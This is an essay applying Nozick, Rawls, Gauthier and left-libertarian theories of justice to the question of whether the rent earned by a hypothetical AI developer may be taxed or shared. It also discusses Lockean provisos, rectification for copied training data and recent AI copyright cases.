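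Nozick anticipates part of this objection. In a footnote he allows that an exchange might change other people's options, but asks whether that would matter if the two parties had used their property in the same way independently (p. 162). He also finds it incomprehensible that envy could ground a claim of justice, but people can object to someone's power over them without envying that person. A better libertarian reply is that a state limited to preventing force, theft and fraud would have few favors to sell, so wealth would buy less political power. But such a state would still leave the owners with the power that comes from controlling something everyone needs.

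Cohen also objects, as the same post explains, that being willing to pay to see Chamberlain play is different from being willing for him to have the money. The sample firm's subscribers want the service. Any one of them who canceled would lose it and reduce the firm's profit by one three-billionth. So they might all dislike the resulting inequality and vote for a tax, yet keep subscribing.

Nozick doubted that people could preserve a pattern voluntarily. They would all have to want it, know which of their actions would upset it, and coordinate with one another (p. 163). A tax would solve the last two problems but not the first, because it also takes money from people who are happy with the new distribution.

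Cohen's most serious charge is that Nozick assumes the property rights he is supposed to defend. Nozick gives people full ownership of their D1 shares, including the right to transfer them untaxed. But people can have some rights over a thing without having all of them, as a library member may borrow a book but not sell it. Egalitarians could say that people may spend their D1 shares on condition that whoever receives the money pays tax on it. If the rate were 70%, Chamberlain would keep $75,000, and taxing away the rest would not deprive him of anything he was entitled to.

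Private property also restricts people's freedom. Freiman's *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, a libertarian reply to Cohen, gives the example of someone who walks into Yankee Stadium without a ticket and is soon thrown out. Similarly, the police would stop anyone who copied the sample firm's model. So Nozick can't simply say that his system leaves people free while a tax interferes with them. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) makes the related complaint that Nozick treats property rights created by states as absolute but rejects the conditions that came with them. This complaint is especially strong against companies that depend on copyrights and patents, and Nozick acknowledges that libertarians disagree about whether those are legitimate (p. 141).

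Defenders of Nozick reply that he isn't assuming anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts his opponents' distribution for the sake of argument and asks how it could become unjust when everyone acts within their rights. If people may not decide what happens to their shares, it is unclear in what sense the shares are theirs. The philosopher Hillel Steiner joked that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created."

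Rawls answers, as in his comparison with the basketball draft, that people know the rules in advance. His critics respond that the rules can't stay the same, because the government must change its taxes when the economy changes unexpectedly if it is to keep helping the poorest as much as possible. Rawls admitted that such adjustments would always be necessary. Transformative AI would be an extreme case of unexpected change. But a government could avoid much of the surprise by announcing now that it will take a set share of any rent, however large.

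The Chamberlain argument is therefore stronger against some policies than others. *Nozick on Justice*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains that the argument depends on how obviously intolerable it would be to forbid people to pay to watch basketball, and that it works only if every alternative to Nozick's theory is just as bad. A tax on the sample firm's rent would not stop anyone from subscribing, and if the government announced it before the investors put their money in, it would not break any promise to them. Nozick's remaining objection is that the subscribers' money would go somewhere they did not send it, though many of them might not mind.

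### What the theory forbids and allows

Under the entitlement theory, a government may not make the sample firm pay anything to help the poor, whether the levy is $2.6 trillion or $26. It makes no difference that the money is rent or that a majority voted for the levy. The only exception would be a levy to correct a past injustice.

Nozick's minimal state protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, all of which costs money. Notes for a 2018 Pomona College course express uncertainty about how he could justify collecting the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his state as more like a business, which charges its paying customers extra to protect people who can't afford the fee. He regards the extra charge as a way to compensate those people, because the state forbids them to enforce their rights in their own way.

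Nozick later softened his position on taxes, and Salsman reports in the *Independent Review* that he came to endorse inheritance taxes. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick suggested that people should be able to leave to others only what they had added to their own inheritance. Someone who inherited a $10 billion stake in the sample firm and died with $25 billion could then pass on $15 billion. The founders could still leave their children everything they had made themselves.

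The entitlement theory allows the owners to give away as much as they like. Cohen notes that Nozick has no objection to people helping one another, only to forcing them to. Nozick complains that other theories of justice deal only with who receives things and leave out the right to give. The owners may also commit themselves by contract, for example by promising shares to their staff, rebates to their customers or part of their future profits to a charity. The minimal state would enforce these contracts.

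How much anyone else received would depend on how many owners wanted to share. In a 1978 essay, Nozick asked how many people would choose socialism if they had a good alternative. He took Israel's kibbutzim, communities whose members shared their property, as a fair test and found that about 6% of the country's adults had chosen them. If the owners of 6% of the sample firm gave away their part of the rent, other people would receive $156 billion a year, and the remaining owners would keep more than $2.4 trillion.

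## Challenges to the developers' claim on its own terms

Nozick's theory protects the sample firm's owners only if the firm justly acquired everything it uses. A critic can therefore accept all of Nozick's principles and still dispute the owners' title. The firm may have claimed things it had to leave for others, or copied work it had no right to copy. Even if every sale was just, the seller may not be entitled to the rent.

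### The water hole and the medical researcher

John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher on whom Nozick drew, thought that people could make unowned land their own by working it, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick's version of this condition, the Lockean proviso, is weaker. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he says that nobody can gain permanent ownership of an unowned thing if losing the freedom to use it leaves other people worse off. Someone who would break this condition may still go ahead if they compensate those people.

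Nozick's main example is a water hole in a desert. Nobody may claim the only one and charge whatever they like for the water. The same limit applies to a person who owns one of several water holes if all the others dry up. That owner has done nothing wrong, but in his view the property right was always subject to the proviso. He adds that the case would be different if the owner's precautions had kept the water hole from drying up.

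Nozick contrasts this with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on certain terms. Patients may die without it, but the researcher hasn't taken anything from them, because they can still get the same chemicals. So a person can own the whole supply of something others need to stay alive without violating the proviso, depending on whether the owner made it or took it from a supply that others could have used.

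The sample firm looks like the medical researcher. It created an AI that would not otherwise exist, and other companies can still collect text and buy computers. But the firm also needs land and electricity. If it bought so much of both that other people couldn't heat their homes or grow food, it would look more like the owner of the water hole. Nozick thinks the proviso forbids buying up all the drinkable water as well as claiming it, though he expects that almost never to happen, because each purchase raises the price of what is left.

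His remarks on patents apply more directly to AI companies. A patent doesn't deprive people of anything that would have existed without the inventor, but it harms someone who invents the same thing independently and is then barred from using it. Nozick concludes that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their own versions, though they might have to prove they didn't copy. Since few people try to reinvent something they already know about, he also suggests a patent should last about as long as independent discovery would have taken.

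Suppose a rival would have built equally good AI two years after the sample firm. By Nozick's rule, the firm's patents should expire after two years. If competition then wiped out its profits, the firm would earn $3 trillion a year for two years, worth about $5.2 trillion at a 10% discount rate. With a one-in-four chance of success, the investors needed success to be worth at least $4 trillion, so they would still have funded the firm. A permanent lead would be worth $30 trillion to the owners.

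This limit doesn't apply to a firm that keeps its methods secret, because Nozick doesn't require anyone to reveal a secret. It would apply if a government granted long patents on AI methods or banned rivals from building similar systems.

### Worse off than what?

Nozick says explicitly that the proviso does not cover losses from competition, as when someone gathers materials, makes a product and takes customers from an existing seller. A translator whose income falls from $60,000 to $20,000 because of AI is worse off, but translators own their skills, not their customers. On this reading, AI could cut every wage in the world without violating the proviso.

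The translator would have a better case if data centers had pushed up the price of housing and power, because then the firm would be using things that other people could have used. Even so, the proviso applies only if people end up worse off than they would have been if nobody could claim things as private property, and Nozick expects only a catastrophe to leave anyone that badly off. The socialist Charles Fourier argued that society should guarantee everyone a minimum because civilization had taken away their freedom to hunt and graze animals. Nozick replied that this compensation would be due only to people for whom civilization was a net loss.

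The table compares three baselines for the translator, who now earns $20,000. It assumes a person could get the equivalent of $2,000 a year from unowned land. The last row adds the $26,000 a year that each of the 100 million poorest people in the country would receive if they shared the sample firm's rent.

| Baseline | Translator's income under it | Loss at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No private property | $2,000 | None |
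| The economy before AI | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| AI under the rules that help the poorest most | $46,000 | $26,000 |

The second baseline is too demanding, because it would have let candle makers claim compensation for the light bulb. Bruenig (2013) proposes the third in *The Nozickian case for Rawls' difference principle*, arguing that using a scarce resource always stops other people from using it, so the fair comparison is with what they would have had under the best alternative arrangement. On that baseline, any system that doesn't follow the difference principle breaks the proviso, because it leaves the least advantaged worse off than they could be.

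Cohen made a similar objection. He imagined someone who claims a beach and charges for admission in return for providing lifeguards. Nobody may be worse off than when the beach was free, but Nozick never asks whether another owner would have run it better and charged less. Nozick could not accept Bruenig's conclusion, since he denies that losing the chance to acquire something counts as being made worse off. But he gives no strong reason for preferring the lowest baseline, and a developer who relies on that baseline needs one. *"Wilt Chamberlain Revisited" Revisited*, a libertarian article, defends Nozick's weak version as more plausible in itself and closer to what Locke intended.

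Some people may already fall below even the lowest baseline. Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall argued in 2017 that the poorest people today, even in rich countries, are worse off than they could expect to be in a hunter-gatherer band. AI could add to their number if machines did nearly all work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, because people who owned nothing could then neither earn a living nor find free land to farm. Nozick says the owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway off it, and people who owned nothing would be in much the same position.

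The owners of land and machines would then owe these people enough to bring them back up to the baseline, but not a share of the rent. Even so, if a billion people had no income, raising each to $2,000 a year would cost $2 trillion a year, or 77% of the sample firm's rent. The firm would owe only part of this, because other owners would also be keeping people off the land.

### Equal shares of natural resources

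Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but they think everyone has an equal claim to the natural world. Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that people who take more than an equal share of natural resources owe everyone else the value of the excess.

Michael Otsuka's *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003) allows people to claim unowned things only if others can claim an equally advantageous share. He measures advantage by people's opportunity for welfare, so those who can earn less may claim more. On an imaginary island, he gives the beaches to the disabled residents and the farmland to the able-bodied ones, who then grow food for the disabled in exchange for access to the sea. Everyone can eat without anyone being forced to work for others. If AI destroyed the value of most people's skills, Otsuka's reasoning would entitle them to a larger share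 of natural resources than they have now.

Neither theory justifies redistributing most of the sample firm's rent. The firm spends $600 billion a year on running its service. If $60 billion of this pays for land, minerals and energy in their natural state, an equal share for each of eight billion people would be $7.50, and it would come from the owners of those resources, who now receive the money. An equal share of the firm's rent would be $325. The left-libertarian claim would be much larger if land became the main limit on growth.

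### Copied books in court

Nozick's principle of rectification applies to holdings that came from an injustice, and developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, much of it without permission. About 125 copyright cases against AI developers were active in the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *Just Take the Cash* (2026). Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports that rights-holders filed eight more that month.

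The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He ruled that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that keeping the pirated library was not. He did not decide whether a company may download pirated books solely for training, as the law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out.

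Anthropic settled the class action for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) estimates the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at $3,127 per claimed work after fees and costs. Authors generally split this equally with their publishers if the publishing contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million.

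The settlement excludes books whose owners did not register their copyright in time. It also leaves authors free to sue over the output of Anthropic's models, and over anything the company did from August 25, 2025 onward. Two groups of lawyers appealed over fees in August 2026, and a class member appealed the settlement's terms.

Another developer, ROSS Intelligence, trained a legal search tool on questions that a contractor had written from thousands of headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not fair use. As National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* explains, ROSS intended to compete directly with Westlaw and could have trained its tool on the judicial opinions themselves, which are free to copy. The judges said they were not deciding the cases about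 generative AI, which writes new text.

Those cases are still open. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria found fair use on the evidence before him, but warned that AI-generated work might dilute the market for books enough to defeat that defense in a better-argued case (Legal 500, *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling*, 2026). In early November, the New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The publishers have evidence of a different kind of harm in a message from the head of ChatGPT, who called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive, period" (Digiday, *Paywall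 violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*).

### Legal rulings and Nozick's principles

A court's finding that copying was legal doesn't show that it was just in Nozick's sense. Whether it was just depends on whether authors own their texts as a farmer owns a field. Libertarians who reject copyright think copying a book wrongs nobody, since the author still has it. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the milder complaint that settlements like this one steer companies away from a fair use fight they might have won.

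If authors own their texts, Nozick's theory doesn't let developers justify unpaid copying by pointing to the benefits of AI, because some people's gains can't justify taking from others. The US Justice Department appealed to those benefits in September 2026, when it supported OpenAI against the New York Times. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026) quotes its view that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm." An AI company's owner who thinks that public benefit excuses unpaid copying can't consistently say that it never excuses a tax.

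Nozick would also treat market harm differently from US courts, which ask how much the copying hurts sales of the original. In his theory, a newspaper has no complaint merely because a chatbot takes its readers. But if the chatbot's maker had stolen the newspaper's articles to build it, the lost readers could count as part of the damage from the theft.

### What the sample firm would owe

Rectification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, means moving from what people hold now to what they would have held if nobody had acted unjustly. So if the sample firm trained on ten million works without permission, its debt depends on what it would have done if it had respected the authors' rights.

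| Basis for payment | Price per work | Total | Share of one year's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying one copy of each work | $20 | $0.2 billion | Under 0.01% |
| The rate in the Anthropic settlement | $3,000 | $30 billion | 1% |
| The US legal maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $1.5 trillion | 50% |

These payments are one-time, while the firm earns its rent every year. AI Central notes that damages in the current cases depend on how many copies a company made and how it got them, not on what it later earns from its models. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment was about 0.1% of the company's value when it listed its shares.

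Buying one copy is a fair comparison only if owning a book includes the right to train on it. If the firm had needed permission, the price would have depended on how the authors bargained. Leaving one book out of ten million would hardly change the model, so an author bargaining alone could have demanded very little. If the authors had bargained as one group, they could have stopped the project, so they could have asked for almost the whole rent of $2.6 trillion a year, or $260,000 per work, before the investors walked away.

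Nozick would not object to authors forming such a group, but they hadn't formed one, so the separate price seems the better guess. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and others have now signed licensing deals with publishers, which provide some evidence of that price. The Third Circuit also counted lost income from licensing training data as part of the harm to Thomson Reuters.

A more radical view is that an initial injustice invalidates the owners' title to everything that came after. Someone who steals a hammer and builds a house with it owes the hammer's owner compensation, but not the house. Someone who steals the timber has a weaker claim to the house. Training text is like the timber because the model couldn't exist without it, but like the hammer because using it doesn't damage it, and its owners never lost it. The firm's other inputs, including $1 trillion of investment, came from people who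 agreed to supply them. Copying without permission therefore supports authors' claim to large compensation, but not to the firm itself.

### AI as collective knowledge

A broader argument is that everyone should share the profits from AI because it rests on knowledge that humanity built up together. Taxpayers paid for some of that knowledge. The US Defense Department funded the network that grew into the internet, and Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks when few companies were interested.

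This argument does little to show that developers stole anything. Scientists publish their results so that other people can use them, and an engineer who uses calculus has stolen nothing. If a developer did copy something that belonged to someone, the developer owes that owner, not humanity.

Publicly funded research is harder for Nozick to dismiss, because governments paid for it with taxes that he compares to forced labor. By his own principles, the taxpayers may have a claim. Suppose governments spent $50 billion on research the sample firm needed, 20 years before it succeeded. With 10% annual interest, the debt would be about $336 billion, or 11% of one year's profit. The firm would owe only part of this, because the governments took the money and thousands of other companies used the same research. The payments would go to past taxpayers, who are not the poorest people.

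The claim that developers received a benefit without paying for it is more plausible, but Nozick denies that receiving a benefit creates a debt. He imagines neighbors who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing music and telling stories. Nozick thinks a resident who has enjoyed listening but never agreed to take part has no duty to take a turn. Developers did more than listen, since they sent out programs to collect the text. Even so, a person who reads every book in a free library does not owe the authors a share of any later income.

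*What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026), in the Journal of Libertarian Studies, considers the related claim that high earners owe society for the infrastructure they use, and argues that it faces difficult economic and philosophical puzzles. One obvious puzzle is that everyone uses the roads and schools, and high earners have usually paid taxes for them already.

Another problem is the size of the debt, because showing that a contribution was necessary does not show what share of the profit is owed for it. The sample firm would earn nothing without public knowledge, but it would also earn nothing without its investors or without chips. If each of these three contributions justified a claim to whatever profit would be lost without it, the claims would add up to $9 trillion a year on a profit of $3 trillion.

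The argument works better as a claim about rent. Eric Mack's *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992) notes that L. T. Hobhouse supported taxing the value of land because the community creates it. An empty lot grows more valuable as a city grows around it, even if its owner does nothing. The sample firm's investors did contribute, but $0.4 trillion a year was enough to pay them for it. The other $2.6 trillion is more like the rising value of the lot, since other people helped to create it and it was not needed to pay the investors.

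### Nozick's rule of thumb

The $1 trillion that developers received from investors may also include fortunes that began with slavery, stolen land or corrupt deals. Nobody could trace all of these past wrongs. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick assumes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and that the poorest people are the most likely to be victims of the worst injustices, or descendants of those victims. He suggests that a rough rule for correcting past wrongs might then be to organize society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible, which is close to Rawls's difference principle.

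Nozick adds that this particular rule may well be implausible, and that introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far. But he accepts that past injustices might make a more extensive state necessary in the short run, and he says nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that rectification could not justify it. This weakens the developers' position considerably. An owner who opposes a tax on rent in Nozick's name has to show that the tax could not be a reasonable way to correct past wrongs, which would be hard in most countries because of their histories of injustice.

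The rule fits old injustices better than recent ones. Most victims of unpaid copying are authors and publishers such as Bloomsbury, so a payment to the poorest would mostly miss them. Courts can identify the owners of 482,460 books, so they don't need a rule of thumb. The rule also doesn't justify a permanent tax, because a debt for past wrongs ends once people have paid it.

### Gretzky's rent

David Gauthier defended markets and individual rights, but he denied that owning a talent includes a right to its factor rent, the part of its price that comes from scarcity and exceeds what is needed to bring the talent into use. His example in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. If a hundred other people could play as well as Gretzky, he would earn far less, although he would be the same player. Gauthier calls the scarcity of a person's skill accidental from that person's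 standpoint. A tax on the rent would leave Gretzky free to stop playing, but he would still choose to play.

Gauthier wants people to divide the rent as they would any gain from cooperation. Each party starts by demanding as much as it could get without driving the others away, and the fairest division makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible. If the sample firm's owners and the rest of society could each demand the whole $2.6 trillion, and money mattered equally to both, each would concede half and receive $1.3 trillion.

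But Gauthier's bargain includes only people who stand to benefit one another by cooperating. If AI left a translator with nothing to offer that others wanted, the translator might be excluded from the bargain. Under the difference principle, the money would go to such people.

Mack replied with Chamberlain's case. If Chamberlain would have played for about $30,000, roughly $220,000 of his $250,000 is rent. Mack argues that the scarcity of his skill may not be accidental, since people sometimes develop a skill because they expect it to be scarce. Part of what looks like rent may also be needed to get them to train for years without knowing whether they will succeed. This is a good point about athletes, but the sample firm's $0.4 trillion already includes a reward for the risk of failure.

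Mack also credits the philosopher Jeffrey Paul with the objection that rents help determine who gets a scarce service. If Chamberlain can earn no more than $30,003 anywhere, fans in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Shreveport can all afford him, and their bids no longer show where people want him most. The same would happen with computing power. Suppose a query costs the sample firm $1, a hospital offers $5 for it and an advertiser offers $3. If a tax takes everything above cost, the firm has no reason to prefer the hospital. If the tax takes 90%, the firm keeps 40 cents from the hospital and 20 cents from the advertiser, so it still serves the hospital first. The objection therefore counts against taking all the rent, but not against taking most of it.

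Mack's other objection is that buyers can earn rent too. If fans pay $250,000 for games they would have paid $300,000 to see, they gain $50,000. Gauthier sometimes defines rent as any return above the cost of supply, and by that definition the sample firm's subscribers collect $11.4 trillion of rent a year, far more than its owners. Anyone who wants to share out rent simply because it is rent would have to explain why the subscribers may keep theirs. Gauthier can avoid this problem by counting only returns that come from scarcity, because three billion subscribers are not scarce. But he would then need some other reason to tax any of the firm's profit that came from customers' ignorance of cheaper services.

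### Who owns the gains from an exchange

The legal scholar Barbara Fried challenged Nozick's principle of transfer itself in *Wilt Chamberlain Revisited* (1995). She accepts that the fans may give away their 25 cents. But an exchange creates a surplus, because each side values what it gets more than what it gives up, and a right to make the exchange does not show who owns that surplus. Nozick assumes that Chamberlain may keep whatever the market will pay for his talent. Fried argues that this is a claim about how much he owned in the first place, which the principle of transfer can't establish.

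An average subscriber to the sample firm values the service at $5,000 a year. Running it costs $200, and $133 more would have been enough to get the firm built. At any price between $333 and $5,000, both sides gain. At $333 the subscriber gets the whole surplus of $4,667, and at $5,000 the owners get it. At the actual price of $1,200, the owners get $867 and the subscriber $3,800. A sale at any of these prices would be voluntary, so people's choice to subscribe does not single out $1,200 as the just price.

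Nozick's defenders can answer that an owner who may refuse to sell for $333 may also hold out for $1,200. That explains why owners may set their price, but a tax on the proceeds leaves their right to refuse intact. The defenders would also have to show that ownership includes a right to keep the whole payment, which Fried says Nozick never does. *"Wilt Chamberlain Revisited" Revisited* replies that Fried's own conclusion does not follow from the Lockean and Nozickian principles she accepts. Even if that is right, it leaves the surplus without a clear owner and doesn't show that it belongs to the seller.

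A different defense comes from the economist Israel Kirzner, who argued that entrepreneurs create what they discover. If nobody else has noticed that people would pay for a certain service, the opportunity might as well not exist, and the person who finds it has brought something new into the world. On this view the profit was never part of a common stock, so nobody else can claim a share of it. Mack similarly suggests that entrepreneurial profits are rents on knowledge that only the entrepreneur has, perhaps for a short time. (Mulligan's question in *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?* (2018) doesn't arise for Kirzner or Nozick, since neither bases ownership on desert.)

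Kirzner's argument fits a founder who saw the potential of AI when hardly anyone else did. It fits much less well if thirty firms are racing to build the same thing, because they all see the opportunity and the winner finishes only slightly before the others would have. Nozick's rule for patents would let the winner collect the reward only for about as long as that head start. Kirzner's argument also does not cover rent from scarce chips, which everyone knows are valuable, or shares that a pension fund bought after the firm's success was in the news.

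## Human talents and model capabilities compared

Philosophers writing about the gains from talent have mostly discussed gifted people. Nozick wrote about Wilt Chamberlain, Gauthier wrote about Wayne Gretzky, and Dworkin feared that an auction of everyone's labor would enslave the talented. But the sample firm sells the work of a trained model, which is a large file of numbers called weights. An argument about a basketball player applies to the firm only if the model resembles the player's talent in the ways the argument depends on.

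### What models and talents have in common

Human talents and model capabilities can both earn a large rent. Rent makes up about 88% of Chamberlain's pay in Mack's version of the case and 87% of the sample firm's profit. In both cases customers pay willingly, and the price is high because few sellers can offer anything as good.

People also hold talents and model capabilities very unequally, partly through luck. Few people could play like Chamberlain, who was more than seven feet tall, and the sample firm's investors won a bet with a one-in-four chance of success.

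In *Left-Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, published on the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog, the left-libertarian Hillel Steiner says most people think singers may keep what they earn through their own hard training. People hesitate a little if the singer's parents arranged the training, and a lot if the voice came from lucky genes. Steiner's example is the tenor Luciano Pavarotti, whose voice probably owed something to all three.

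A model's abilities come from a similar mix of sources. Some come from the firm's own engineering, and some from outsiders whose research and writing the firm used. Others depend on facts of nature that somebody had to discover, such as the tendency of neural networks to improve as they get bigger. So far, Rawls and the luck egalitarians could treat the model much as they treat a voice.

### Taxing a model conscripts nobody

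Self-ownership covers a person's "own person and powers," as Cohen puts it. These powers include natural abilities such as a singer's voice, but not an AI model.

Even the tax on ability that Rawls rejected would force nobody into a job if it fell on models. Suppose a government taxed the sample firm on what its models could earn, whether or not it used them. A firm that left a model worth $10 billion a year idle would still owe the tax, but it could license the model or sell it, and nobody would have to change jobs. (Such a tax would be a bad idea if the firm was holding the model back because it was dangerous.)

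*Self-Ownership and the Limits of Libertarianism* treats the dispute about taxing wages as one about which rights self-ownership includes. Someone like Rawls could say that people have a right to choose their work but not to all the income from it, while Nozick thinks they have both rights. A government can tax a model without settling which rights self-ownership includes.

Rawls and Dworkin have no reason to exempt the model from redistribution as they exempt talented people's time. Nozick can't compare taxing the model's earnings to forced labor, but his main claim still applies because it covers all property.

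The firm also depends on knowledge in its researchers' heads, which they take with them when they leave. A levy on that knowledge would again be a tax on talent, and all the old objections to such a tax would apply.

### Sharing the capability itself

Nobody can give Gretzky's skill to someone else, so the only way to share the gains from it is to share the money. But a computer can copy a model's weights perfectly, so a government or an owner could share the capability itself.

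*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) includes this possibility in an economic model in which AI has replaced all human labor. One number determines who receives the AI labor. If it is zero, every household gets an AI worker that exactly replaces its own labor, so nobody's income changes. If it is one, households get AI labor in proportion to their wealth. Suppose there are 100 units of AI labor for two households, one with $100,000 and the other with $900,000. At zero, each household gets 50 units, and at one, the poorer household gets 10 and the richer 90.

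Sharing access can also do more good than sharing money. The sample firm charges $1,200 a year for a service that costs $200 to run. Suppose a billion people go without it because each would pay at most $600 a year. Giving them access would cost the firm $200 billion a year, about 8% of its rent, and would be worth $600 billion to them. The same amount in cash would be worth only $200 billion. But the firm would have to stop its paying subscribers from switching to the free service, or it would lose the profits that pay for the gift.

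A village given only an AI system's weights would gain very little, because it could not run the system without chips and electricity. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that when AI makes software and design cheap, land, energy connections, human attention and specialized computing power can stay scarce. In its model, people's access to scarce resources depends on what they can spend and which assets they own.

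Copying also changes the debate between Gauthier and Mack over whether a skill like Gretzky's is scarce by accident. The sample firm's model is scarce on purpose, because the firm keeps the weights secret and the law punishes anyone who steals them. But secrecy does not make the model more useful, so this deliberate scarcity gives the owners little claim to a reward. Nozick would answer that nobody has to reveal a secret. That supports letting the firm keep its weights secret, but it adds nothing to his case against taxing the income from them.

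### Who can still refuse

A surgeon who dislikes a tax can work fewer hours or retire. Jeffers (2022), in *The Rent Tax Is Too Damn Low*, attributes the waste that taxes cause to reactions like this. If apples cost $1 and a government adds a 50-cent tax, people who would have paid $1.20 stop buying them and spend the money on something they like less. Jeffers calls people who make such decisions economic agents. He suggests instead taxing "economic patients", people in no position to make a relevant decision, or taxing agents whose behavior the government wants to change. He argues that a better choice of what to tax could also respect people's ownership of their labor.

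Jeffers has people in mind, but a finished model fits his description of a patient well. A tax doesn't make it work any less, but can affect whether investors choose, before training begins, to fund the model.

A surgeon may need a reason to work every week, while investors need a reason only once, when they decide to build a model. This contrast helps Rawls, because the difference principle allows high incomes only as far as incentives require them. It also limits the hard bargaining that Cohen criticized, since a surgeon can threaten every year to work less, but investors can make a similar threat only once for each model. However, if competitors overtook every model within a year, investors would have to decide again each year, and the government would rarely find a finished model that was still valuable. Nozick's position does not change, since he never defended Chamberlain's pay as an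 incentive.

### Building a talent on purpose

The owners have a better argument about how a model gets its abilities. Nobody is born with a model, so Rawls's point about undeserved talents does not apply directly, and the sample firm's investors chose to spend $1 trillion building one.

Steiner thinks Rawls is wrong even about children. Children don't choose their abilities, but their parents choose many of them by paying for music lessons and helping with homework. Only the genes come from nature, so Steiner wants to tax parents on the value of the genetic information they pass on and give the money to parents whose children inherit less valuable genes. By his reasoning, nearly everything in a model is a product of choice, so he would share out only the value of the natural resources behind it. In an earlier example, that was $60 billion a year, or 2% of the firm's profit.

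Rawls can reply that class and later good fortune are arbitrary too, and that the investors needed both. Suppose four firms each spent $1 trillion on the same plan, and only one succeeded. Rawls can also argue that all four chose the cost and took the risk, so cost and risk cannot explain why one should get $3 trillion a year and the others nothing. They do explain why the winner needed at least $0.4 trillion, which Rawls would already let the owners keep.

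Luck egalitarians have to concede more to model owners. They let people keep what they gain from choices made on fair terms, and building a model is much more of a choice than being born with a good voice. But few other people had the chance to make the same choice, which is still a difficulty for the owners.

### Skill and self-respect

People often see their talents as part of who they are. A translator who loses her work to AI may feel that she is no longer good at anything that matters, and money alone won't fix that. A levy on the sample firm's rent does no similar harm, because a pension fund that owns shares has no sense of self, and a founder who sees the company as a life's work could go on running it.

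Nozick discussed the same kind of injury in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can make 15 jump shots in 150 tries, while everyone else can make only one. The man thinks he is very good until the professional player Jerry West comes along. Nozick concludes that self-esteem depends on comparison, and that societies do best when people value many different things, so that more of them can excel at something.

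AI could weaken this remedy, because one model can outdo most people at translation, law and programming. But people still play chess and admire the best human players, long after computers began to beat the world champion. If people mainly compare themselves with other people, AI may hurt their self-esteem less than their pay.

In a passage that Mack quotes in the notes to *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, Gauthier says that European technology turned practices Native Americans had needed for survival "into a form of play." Translators who kept translating for pleasure would be in a much milder version of that position, because they would not also have lost their land.

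Some economists suggest paying people to work so they keep the benefits of having a job. Korinek and Lockwood report a result by Korinek and Juelfs that supports this only if work does people good in ways they don't take into account. If a translator knows how much she enjoys her job, she can decide for herself whether to do it for low pay. But if she doesn't realize how lonely she would be without it, a payment that depends on working might help her.

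Rawls, Arneson and Cohen can take account of this loss more easily than Dworkin, who looks only at resources. Nozick takes self-esteem seriously but does not think anyone has a right to it.

### When everyone's skill loses value at once

A great new singer takes listeners from other singers but does not affect electricians, whereas a model could reduce the pay of translators, accountants and programmers in the same year. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* treats automating a task as a transfer of the income from the worker to the AI's owner, and counts any gain in productivity separately.

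In practice, customers would get some of the money too. Suppose wages make up half of gross world product, or $75 trillion, and the sample firm's AI takes over a tenth of that work. Workers lose $7.5 trillion a year unless they find other jobs. If subscribers use the AI only for that work, they pay $3.6 trillion for it and save $3.9 trillion. The firm's whole rent of $2.6 trillion would cover about 35% of the workers' loss, so compensating them fully would also require collecting money from the customers who save.

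This weakens Nozick's Chamberlain example, in which the people who stay at home lose nothing. It is also a problem for Rawls, who describes society as cooperation for mutual advantage, because people whose work nobody needs have little to offer in return for a share. But people behind the veil of ignorance don't know whether anyone will need their work, so they have a strong reason to protect those whose skills lose their value.

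### The labor inside the model

An entitlement theorist might reply that a tax on the model's earnings does take something from people. Researchers designed the model and savers gave up other spending to pay for it, so the tax takes some of what their work and saving produced.

This reply is weaker than it sounds. Steiner holds that people own any labor they haven't contracted away, and the researchers contracted theirs away for a salary. A tax on the model therefore takes no more from them than a tax on a house takes from the bricklayers who built it.

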